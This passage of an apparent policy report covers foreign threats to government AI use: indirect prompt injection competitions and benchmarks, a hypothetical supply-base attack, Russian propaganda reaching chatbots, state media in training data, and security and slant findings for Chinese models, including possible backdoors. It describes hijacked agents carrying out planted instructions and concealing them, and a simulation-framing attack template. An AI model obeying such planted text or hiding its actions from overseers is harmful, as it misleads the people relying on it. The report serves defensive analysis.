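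CAISI later helped analyse a much larger public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer concealed what had happened. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

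The rates are low partly because the total includes every practice attempt, and attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. However, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

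They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model, while none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One template, in which the agent was told that it was inside a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An adversary could therefore develop an attack on a commercial model and have a fair chance of using it successfully against an agency that uses a different one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that buyers should compare robustness directly, because it differs sharply between models and doesn't simply follow capability.

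### Are newer models safer?

Newer models resist known attacks better. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 had the best result then seen on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, and calls the later Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of this kind. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that one technique, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker and used its attacks to strengthen GPT-5.6, so the improvement may be smaller against attackers who use different methods.

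Results in less restricted settings are worse. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026), whose company sells AI security, tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 hostile scenarios. Every model failed in most of them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the low failure rates in the competition, because a model that resists 99 attempts in a scenario and fails on the hundredth has a failure rate of 1 per cent per attempt but has still failed in that scenario.

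A model's vulnerability to attack can depend more on the setting in which it is used than on the model itself. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with added safeguards.

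If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance of success in a single attempt. With p at 17.8 per cent, it would pass 99 per cent after 25 attempts. The measured rate was well below that even after 200, so some tasks probably resist almost every attempt while others give way quickly. An agency should find out which of its own tasks are the weak ones, because an average hides them.

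### Checks at the time of use

A simple consistency test would have caught the altered stock record. Today's stock should equal yesterday's stock, plus deliveries, minus filters issued:

170 + 0 − 10 = 160.

If the record shows 460 filters, 300 are unexplained. A careful intruder would also forge a delivery record for 300 filters, and the equation would balance again. To detect that, the base needs a source the intruder doesn't control, such as the carrier's log or a physical count of the shelf. A hash of the database would not help much, because stock records are supposed to change every day.

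Similar checks work against the other two attacks. The officers can ask headquarters whether it abolished the reserve, or let the assistant take policy only from a folder that few people can edit. An order marked as delivered with no matching entry in the carrier's log should raise an alarm, even if the assistant's summary looks normal.

The next defence is to limit what a model may do on its own. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists several such limits in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), including human authorisation for consequential actions, validation of output before and during use, and a rule-based fallback in case the AI fails. GAO wrote them as policy options for AI security tools, but they would suit a supply assistant too.

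But they would not have protected the base from the altered record. Requiring people to approve the assistant's actions has no effect when the harm is that nobody placed an order. A rule-based fallback that reads the same false record makes the same mistake. The base would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the assistant or its database, such as a weekly physical count.

Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that protect against hidden instructions by keeping untrusted text away from whatever controls the agent's actions. For example, one component could read the delivery note and pass on only an item, a quantity and a date, while another updates the orders without seeing the note. A hidden command could not then reach the second component. The sender could still lie about the quantity, but the consistency test can catch that. Monitoring the agent while it works gives another chance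 to stop a harmful action.

Human review is a weaker safeguard if the reviewer sees only the model's conclusion. The officer at the base reviewed the summary, but a reviewer who also had yesterday's stock figure and the carrier's log could have spotted the false record in a minute. +972 Magazine, cited in the politics and technology newsletter Programmable Mutter, reported that the Israeli army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind the lists produced by Lavender, a system it used to select targets in Gaza. One source described the human role as often no more than a "rubber stamp". Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, adds that stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure make decisions less reliable, especially when time is short. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) is concerned that decision support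 also lets armed forces generate and attack targets faster and on a larger scale, which leaves less time to check each one.

Congress has acted on only part of the problem. Finch describes provisions in the 2026 defence authorisation act that require the Pentagon to secure its AI models and their training data. A stock database that a finished model only reads is neither a model nor training data, so these provisions don't cover it.

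### How new is this?

*Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Kwik and Wiese, 2025) traces military deception back thousands of years. Deceiving an enemy's computers dates back at least to the Vietnam War, when the US Air Force used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos in order to attack North Vietnamese supply routes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the expensive project mildly successful at best and says that the enemy on the ground easily spoofed it. Studies of military deception had also covered machine learning before *The Data Is the Target* appeared. For example, *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a student thesis from the Marine Corps staff college, tested ways to deceive machine learning systems on simulated data.

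Altered records and false sensor readings are therefore old methods with a new target, the model. Instructions hidden in what the model reads are a bigger change. Forged orders are old too, but a model might carry out an order written at the bottom of a stranger's delivery note and then hide that from a superior, which a supply clerk would not do.

Attackers can also rehearse an attack thousands of times, which was never possible when the target was an enemy's human staff. Anyone can buy access to a commercial model and test attacks on it until one works. This advantage is smaller against a classified system. The competition's participants saw the conversation and the target action in advance, but a foreign intelligence service would first have to learn which documents the system reads and which tools it can use, perhaps from an insider.

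## Propaganda that reaches chatbots

An adversary who cannot reach an agency's files can still publish on the open web, which supplies text that models learn from and pages that chatbots find when they search. The best-known attempt to influence chatbots this way is Russia's Pravda network, a group of websites that copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk. Its articles turn up in chatbots' answers, but researchers disagree about how often, mainly because they ask the chatbots different questions.

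### Fifteen million articles and few readers

CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts 15,046,455 articles on 88 websites in 47 languages between June 2023 and 28 October 2026. The sites only republish posts from Telegram channels, official websites and Russian state media such as the news agency TASS. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025. Neither action identifies the official or agency that gives TigerWeb orders, if one does.

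CheckFirst, a Finnish company, describes the network as still growing. Its archive is growing, but its output fell from about 18,600 articles a day in 2025 (6.8 million in total) to about 17,300 a day in the first ten months of 2026 (5.2 million in total). Some older figures look too high. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put the output for 2024 alone at 3.6 million articles, but CheckFirst's newer count, which leaves out suspected duplicates, implies only about 3 million for 2023 and 2024 combined.

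Hardly anyone seems to read the Pravda network's sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found that the network's English site gives web crawlers a full directory of its pages, which speeds up copying. DFRLab considers the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of language models. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

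This evidence doesn't prove what the operators want. Any website built to attract search traffic provides such a directory, and nobody has shown that Dougan speaks for the network. The operators may also want to impress their funders, since Kremlin campaigns have been known to exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and 15 million articles could help them do that. The evidence fits an operation aimed at machines, but it fits one aimed at search engines about as well as one aimed at chatbots.

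### One answer in three, or one in twenty

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that NewsGuard had tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33 per cent of the time.

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) confirmed a false claim, 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, and four did both.

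The citations depended strongly on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Example | Answers | Citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | Whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | Whether Zelensky banned Truth Social | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Claims found only in Pravda stories | Whether the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

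Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds only the propaganda. The researchers see little evidence of "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web to influence models, because they would expect successful grooming to affect all kinds of questions.

Results varied widely by product. Copilot cited Pravda sites in 28 of its 104 answers, Grok in six, and the other two in none. Gemini, one of the two that never cited Pravda, gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim. Most of the falsehoods in the study therefore can't be traced to Pravda through citations. They could have come from other websites, training data or a bad guess.

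The way researchers word their questions could account for most of the gap between the two studies. Alyukov and colleagues asked plainly whether something had happened. NewsGuard's regular audits use three styles, as Euronews (2025) describes: a neutral question, a leading one that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious one written to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Imagine a chatbot that repeats a false claim in 5 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 20 per cent to leading ones and 75 per cent to malicious ones. An audit with equal numbers of each would report

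(5 + 20 + 75)/3 ≈ 33 per cent,

and an audit with only neutral questions would report 5 per cent for the same chatbot. These numbers are invented, but NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, so nobody outside the company can work out the real ones. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse it of counting some answers as repetitions when the chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation.

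The 5 per cent figure is the better guide to what ordinary users see. But the academic study's subtitle goes too far in attributing the citations to "information gaps, not manipulation". Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, points out that the two findings are compatible, because propaganda does best where nothing else fills the gap. A newly invented story always starts in a data void, since there is no real event for reporters to have covered. Where propaganda surfaces is also very weak evidence of why someone published it.

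Alyukov and colleagues argue that the risk is limited because users encounter propaganda only when they ask very specific questions about poorly covered topics, but intelligence analysts often ask such questions.

### The audits of 2026

The most informative recent test is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), because it compared chatbots with the search engines that people would otherwise use. NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots in July. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected a question that asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots left a falsehood completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did.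 The AI summaries above search results did worse than both.

Other audits, generally using harder questions, found more problems. The think tank Demos tested five models with material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that 16.6 per cent of the 3,000 answers served the propaganda operation's purpose. Another 30.9 per cent discussed its claims without warning that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model, available only through its developer interface. The model's age is a fair objection, but an agency that builds its own tools would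 use such an interface.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested chatbots only on topics that Russian sites promote and mainstream media ignore. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70 per cent of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71 per cent. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that nobody had confirmed it, as a careful analyst would. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, or about 20 per cent of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48 per cent and about 34 per cent. Mistral was also inconsistent. When asked eight times whether Russia had captured a particular village, it gave answers ranging from an unqualified yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

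NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time in January, but the claims were about the news in general. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) quotes the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, as finding that state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57 per cent of answers about global conflicts. This figure can't be compared with the other percentages because a chatbot can cite a state outlet to contradict it.

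Nor do the audits show whether chatbots are getting better or worse at this, because no two of them asked the same questions.

### Live search and training data

Pravda articles can get into a chatbot's answers through live search or training data, and a false answer alone doesn't show which. To show that search is responsible, a researcher can check which pages the chatbot read and then ask again with search turned off. Counting the links in the answer isn't enough, because GDI found that Claude sometimes used search results without citing them. If search is the cause, the chatbot's company can block the site within hours.

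It is much harder to show that a model has absorbed propaganda from its training data, because the text has to be in the developer's collection, survive the filters and then change what the model produces. DFRLab found partial evidence for the Pravda network by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers take their training text. It found about 40,000 English Pravda articles by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release of the archive, they would make up only 0.002 per cent of its roughly 2 billion items.

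DFRLab tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had absorbed propaganda by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a story about American "biolabs" in Ukraine from the state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of that operation's sites. The test was inconclusive for Pravda because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed.

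DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the Pravda articles "will almost certainly skew" future models. Its own Doppelgänger result casts doubt on this, since those pages were in the archive and left no detectable trace. DFRLab also cites the 250-document experiments, but those relied on a rare trigger, which a false claim about Ukraine lacks. When Graf and colleagues planted a preference without a trigger, post-training removed most of it. For now, there is good evidence that Pravda reaches chatbots through search, but hardly any that it has changed a model through training.

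### State media in training data

The evidence for absorption is much stronger for ordinary state-controlled media, which governments write for human readers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied China in detail in *State media control influences large language models*. They use the term "state-coordinated media" instead of "propaganda" because people use the word "propaganda" to discredit media they oppose.

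The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set of about 189 million Chinese documents. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents were on known government or news sites. Other sites had copied the text, so a filter that blocked the known sites would have missed most of it.

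Developers of commercial models keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues tested what those models had memorized. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of these phrases, at least as high a share as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

The team tested the effect of such text by training Llama 2, a small open-weight model, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, and random Chinese web text had the weakest. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, as did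 the version trained on random web text. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, however, so the same articles would probably have less effect on a model trained on more Chinese text.

The effect was strongest in Chinese, so Waight and colleagues tested a commercial model, GPT-3.5, by asking it the same questions in Chinese and in English. They translated each pair of answers into one language and had nine research assistants compare them. The assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to favour the government more in the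 local language where the press was less free.

Messing, who co-wrote the study, repeated its main tests on current models. Every model he tested is still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models have memorised more of the state media phrases.

The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and people who live under a censored press may write more favourably about their government for other reasons. The Chinese case is more convincing because the team traced text from government scripts into a training set and then showed experimentally how it affects a model. Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintentional. If so, it is not hostile influence in the strict sense, but the result gives governments a reason to try it deliberately.

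An agency can check for this slant by asking a model the same question in two languages, but it has to test every model separately. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four models, built on the same base and adapted for different language communities, on ten Russian narratives about the war. The model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, while the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most firmly.

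### What the government can do

AI developers can't tell who runs and pays for a website by reading it, but intelligence agencies can sometimes find out. The government could pass such findings to developers, as it already does with warnings about malware. The technical means exist, since CheckFirst sells a feed that sends security teams new Pravda articles and the network's known web addresses every day, in a standard format for threat data.

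Published lists would also reach small developers and researchers. European authorities already produce lists that people use. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian propaganda out of the model's training data and cites the Latvian media regulator's decisions on which sites to restrict. When Copilot cited a site called AmigoNews for a false story about Taiwan, NewsGuard could trace the site to a network of 13 fake news sites that French officials had already identified.

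Lists do less than their supporters hope, however. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed, at 10 and 13, presumably because other sites had repeated the claims. Developers who filter training data by web address face the same problem, as the copied Chinese articles show.

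Audits may be a better use of public money if the auditors publish their questions, include neutral ones and compare the results with ordinary search. NPR's test needed only 180 chatbot answers. An agency could run a similar test on its own tools, using the obscure questions its analysts actually ask. Alyukov and colleagues also want AI companies to release aggregated data on how people use chatbots. Without that data, nobody can say how often users encounter propaganda.

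The United States has closed or reduced most of the offices that would do this work. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress declined to renew it, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025. In February 2025, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA placed on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. That August, the Director of National Intelligence announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence.

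CEPA's *Russian propaganda infects AI chatbots* also points to the cuts at Voice of America and Radio Free Europe. If data voids are the main problem, these broadcasters' reporting matters at least as much as a list of bad sites, even though they do not track propagandists. They cover places and languages that few other outlets do, which gives chatbots reliable articles to find.

Supporters of the closures argue that the offices threatened free speech. Rubio accused the State Department's office of working to silence Americans. An official list of propaganda sites could grow to include lawful opinion, and a company that wants federal contracts might treat the list as an order. American law protects even the readers of foreign propaganda. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request "communist political propaganda" from abroad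 before the post office would deliver it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. Alyukov and colleagues, who have no stake in the American dispute, warn that alarm about disinformation increases support for repressive policies.

The government can answer much of this objection by listing sites based on who controls them, regardless of the opinions they publish. It could publish its evidence, let owners appeal and leave developers free to ignore the list. Sanctions already work in a similar way, and the United States has imposed them on the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Companies that hope for government contracts would still feel pressure to follow the list, and a promise not to punish them for ignoring it would remove only part of that pressure.

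The objection is weak when an agency uses the list for its own systems, because the government may choose what its own staff rely on. Even then, labeling the listed sources would usually serve analysts better than blocking them. Propaganda gives analysts useful intelligence about what Moscow wants people to believe, as long as they can see that it comes from Moscow.

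## Chinese models in American use

Americans can also be exposed to a foreign government's slant directly, by using a model built under that government's rules. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and Chinese companies make some of the most capable models that anyone can download for free. Critics say that these models send data to China, give slanted answers, are easy to manipulate and may hide backdoors. The evidence is much stronger for some of these charges than for others.

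### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance.

CAISI tested the models against indirect prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents using leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that attacks aimed at stealing two-factor login codes succeeded 37 per cent of the time against R1-0528 and 4 per cent against the American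 models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak with openly malicious requests, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of them and the American models 8 per cent.

To measure political slant, CAISI used CCP-Narrative-Bench, a State Department set of questions about Chinese history and politics. The version used in 2025 had 190 questions, according to the security news site iHLS. Each question comes with inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party makes about the subject, and evaluators check whether the model's answer agrees with them. If question q has n_q such claims and the answer agrees with a_q of them, the model's score over Q questions is

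score = (1/Q) × Σ (a_q/n_q).

An answer that repeats one of four claims scores 25 per cent. A model could also average 25 per cent by repeating every claim on a quarter of the questions and none on the rest, which would mislead an analyst in a different way. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American ones, but that ratio doesn't show which pattern occurred or how common the claims were.

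CAISI's later work includes results that favour Chinese models, which weakens the suspicion that the announcement was meant to promote American AI. A reader might suspect this because the announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates".

### Which findings still hold

CAISI has since tested several newer models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Congress still calls Z.ai by its former name, Zhipu.

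| Finding of September 2025 | Later evidence | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models trail the best American ones | V4 Pro was about 8 months behind, and GLM-5.2 matched a model released 6 months earlier | Yes, for Chinese models in general |
| A comparable American model costs less | V4 Pro was cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks | No |
| DeepSeek's models are much easier to hijack | Public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, but tailored attacks beat it sooner than American models | Only in part for GLM-5.2 |
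| DeepSeek's models answer most jailbroken requests | GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak | Not for GLM-5.2 |
| DeepSeek's models repeat party narratives more often | Kimi K2 Thinking did so in Chinese, but much less in other languages | Yes in Chinese in late 2025, with no CAISI scores for V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 |

The cost finding changed most clearly. In 2025, an American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. When CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. Both comparisons are of limited use to a company that downloads the weights, because it pays for its own computing instead of paying the developer's prices.

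CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) complicates the security findings. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on the model through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. It then used an automated system to develop attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working cyberattacks step by step.

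In the security tests, the American models ran with their companies' extra filters, while the Chinese models ran without any. This comparison is fair for a buyer, since downloaded weights come without filters, but it partly measures the filters rather than the models. An agency might narrow the gap by running GLM-5.2 with good filters of its own.

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's political slant varied by language. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, about the same as R1-0528, but only 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI used an expanded set of questions, so these scores aren't comparable with those from September 2025. An agency that tested Kimi only in English would miss most of the slant that its analysts working in Chinese would encounter.

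CAISI's assessments of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 don't cover political narratives, and neither does *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This gap is surprising, since the president asked CAISI in his AI Action Plan to look for malign foreign influence in these models, and questions for testing them on political narratives already exist.

### Political words and insecure code

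In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike (2025) reported that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

CrowdStrike tested each model on 50 coding tasks, combining each task with 121 versions of the standing instructions. Most versions added an irrelevant detail, such as the code being for a financial institution based in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, which produced 30,250 answers per model. Another model graded the security of the code, and agreed with a human grader about whether code was vulnerable on 91 per cent of 85 samples.

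When the prompt included no added detail, 19 per cent of R1's programs were vulnerable. The rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, but the rise is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent of the original rate.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the instructions produced only 250 answers, so the difference amounts to about 20 programs. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

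√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 3.8 percentage points.

By luck alone, about one or two of the other 120 versions would show a rise of 8.2 points or more. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. This pattern is harder to attribute to luck, but the company published few of the figures behind it. *SecDrift* (2026) found no consistent effect on code security from naming an industry in the prompt. The choice of model mattered more, with flaw rates ranging from 11.6 to 16.1 per cent among models that wrote code for every prompt. The study didn't test political words, so it doesn't contradict CrowdStrike, but it shows how easily small differences between prompts can appear and disappear.

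R1's refusals are clearer evidence that censorship is in the weights. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost never refused. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's online filters and could read its reasoning. Sometimes the reasoning contained a plan for a complete answer, followed by a remark that the group was sensitive, and R1 then refused.

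Someone could have planted the insecure code deliberately, but CrowdStrike's examples give some reason to doubt it. Chinese intelligence has an obvious interest in Uyghur and Tibetan organisations, and a small rise in flaws would be hard to distinguish from ordinary bad programming. An attacker, though, would want flaws that work reliably and escape notice. In one example, R1 wrote code that was not valid PHP, the language requested. In another, it built a website for a Uyghur group and left the administrators' page open to anyone. CrowdStrike also tested prompts that mentioned the most valuable targets, a government organisation and the United States, but its examples of significant triggers include neither.

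CrowdStrike considers a side effect of censorship training a more plausible explanation. The training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and this association may have made its code worse. In the best-known experiments on a related effect, called emergent misalignment, training a model to write insecure code also made it hostile in unrelated conversations. CrowdStrike suggests that the reverse happened here, with political disapproval leading to poor code, but says it lacks the information to be sure.

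A side effect of censorship training is a better explanation for R1's worse code than a deliberate backdoor, which would probably be neater. Researchers could test this more directly by giving a clean model only censorship training and measuring whether its code gets worse on the same prompts. The cause matters little to a Tibetan organisation that uses R1, since it gets worse code either way, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to accuse DeepSeek of sabotage.

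### Who uses Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They obtained documents and briefings from three companies.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) explains that DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot AI model. The public learned this only after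 an independent developer identified the underlying model.

The Anysphere case bears most directly on federal security. Airbnb's assistant can give a guest a wrong answer, but a coding model can put flaws into programs that other organisations then rely on. A contractor could have used Composer 2 for federal work without knowing it was using a Chinese model.

The chairmen also report that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the leading site for open models over the previous year. This share shows great interest in the models, but it does not measure how much of the economy depends on them. One company may download a model many times for testing, while another downloads it once and serves millions of customers. Spending figures would not measure this dependence either, since neither Airbnb nor DoorDash paid a Chinese developer anything.

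Their main historical comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment spread before Congress paid $5 billion to remove it. They think AI is worse in one respect, because companies can copy, adapt and rename a model until nobody knows where it came from. However, their own evidence suggests that AI models can be replaced faster than the radio equipment on thousands of towers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, but said it could switch most other uses almost immediately.

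Several of the report's other arguments have little to do with whether Americans should run these models. The chairmen cite a September advisory in which the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which here means training their own models on the answers of American ones without permission. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens this way. If the accusation is true, it is a good reason to protect American models better, but an American company would not prevent distillation by giving up Qwen.

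Cyberattackers would still have the weights of Chinese open-weight models if every American company deleted its copy. The chairmen warn that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete attacks by itself, and that removing most of its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400. They also describe an attacker who reportedly used a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks.

Concerns about dependence are better supported. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that has built its products around free Chinese models could lose access to newer versions. This would affect availability rather than integrity, because the copies it already has would keep working as before.

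Smalley summarises the report's 12 recommendations in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The chairmen want an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic testing of Chinese models. They would bar those models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

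### Four risks, and what hosting at home changes

Running the weights on American machines has a different effect on each of the four risks:

| Risk | Main source | If the weights run on American machines |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to China | The developer's app or online service | Almost disappears |
| Slanted answers | Training, and filters in the online service | The slant from training remains |
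| Weak security | Training, and missing filters | Remains, but the operator can add filters |
| Hidden backdoors | Training | Remain, but the operator can search the weights |

DeepSeek's own service stores users' prompts, the answers and information about their devices on servers in China, according to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*. A model's weights are numbers and cannot open a network connection, so a model on an American server sends data to its developer only if the surrounding software does. The chairmen accept that American hosting substantially reduces this risk, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It does not remove the risk entirely, because someone could hijack an agent and make it send the data out.

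The word "backdoor" adds to the confusion because it can refer to a flaw in ordinary software or in a model's weights. The Center for Internet Security reports that researchers found an apparently deliberate backdoor in DeepSeek's code, with links to servers controlled by the Chinese government. That backdoor would be in ordinary software, so it would not affect a company that downloads only the weights. A backdoor in the weights would be present wherever the model ran.

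The evidence on slanted answers is mixed. The Falun Gong refusals that CrowdStrike found came from the weights alone, so hosting did not remove them. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with a version that Amazon hosts, using 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. R1's answers differed markedly from those of a comparison group of mostly Western models, but the Amazon version's did not. Neither version stood out on American political subjects. The study doesn't establish why the versions differed, but the difference is a reason for buyers to test the version they will use.

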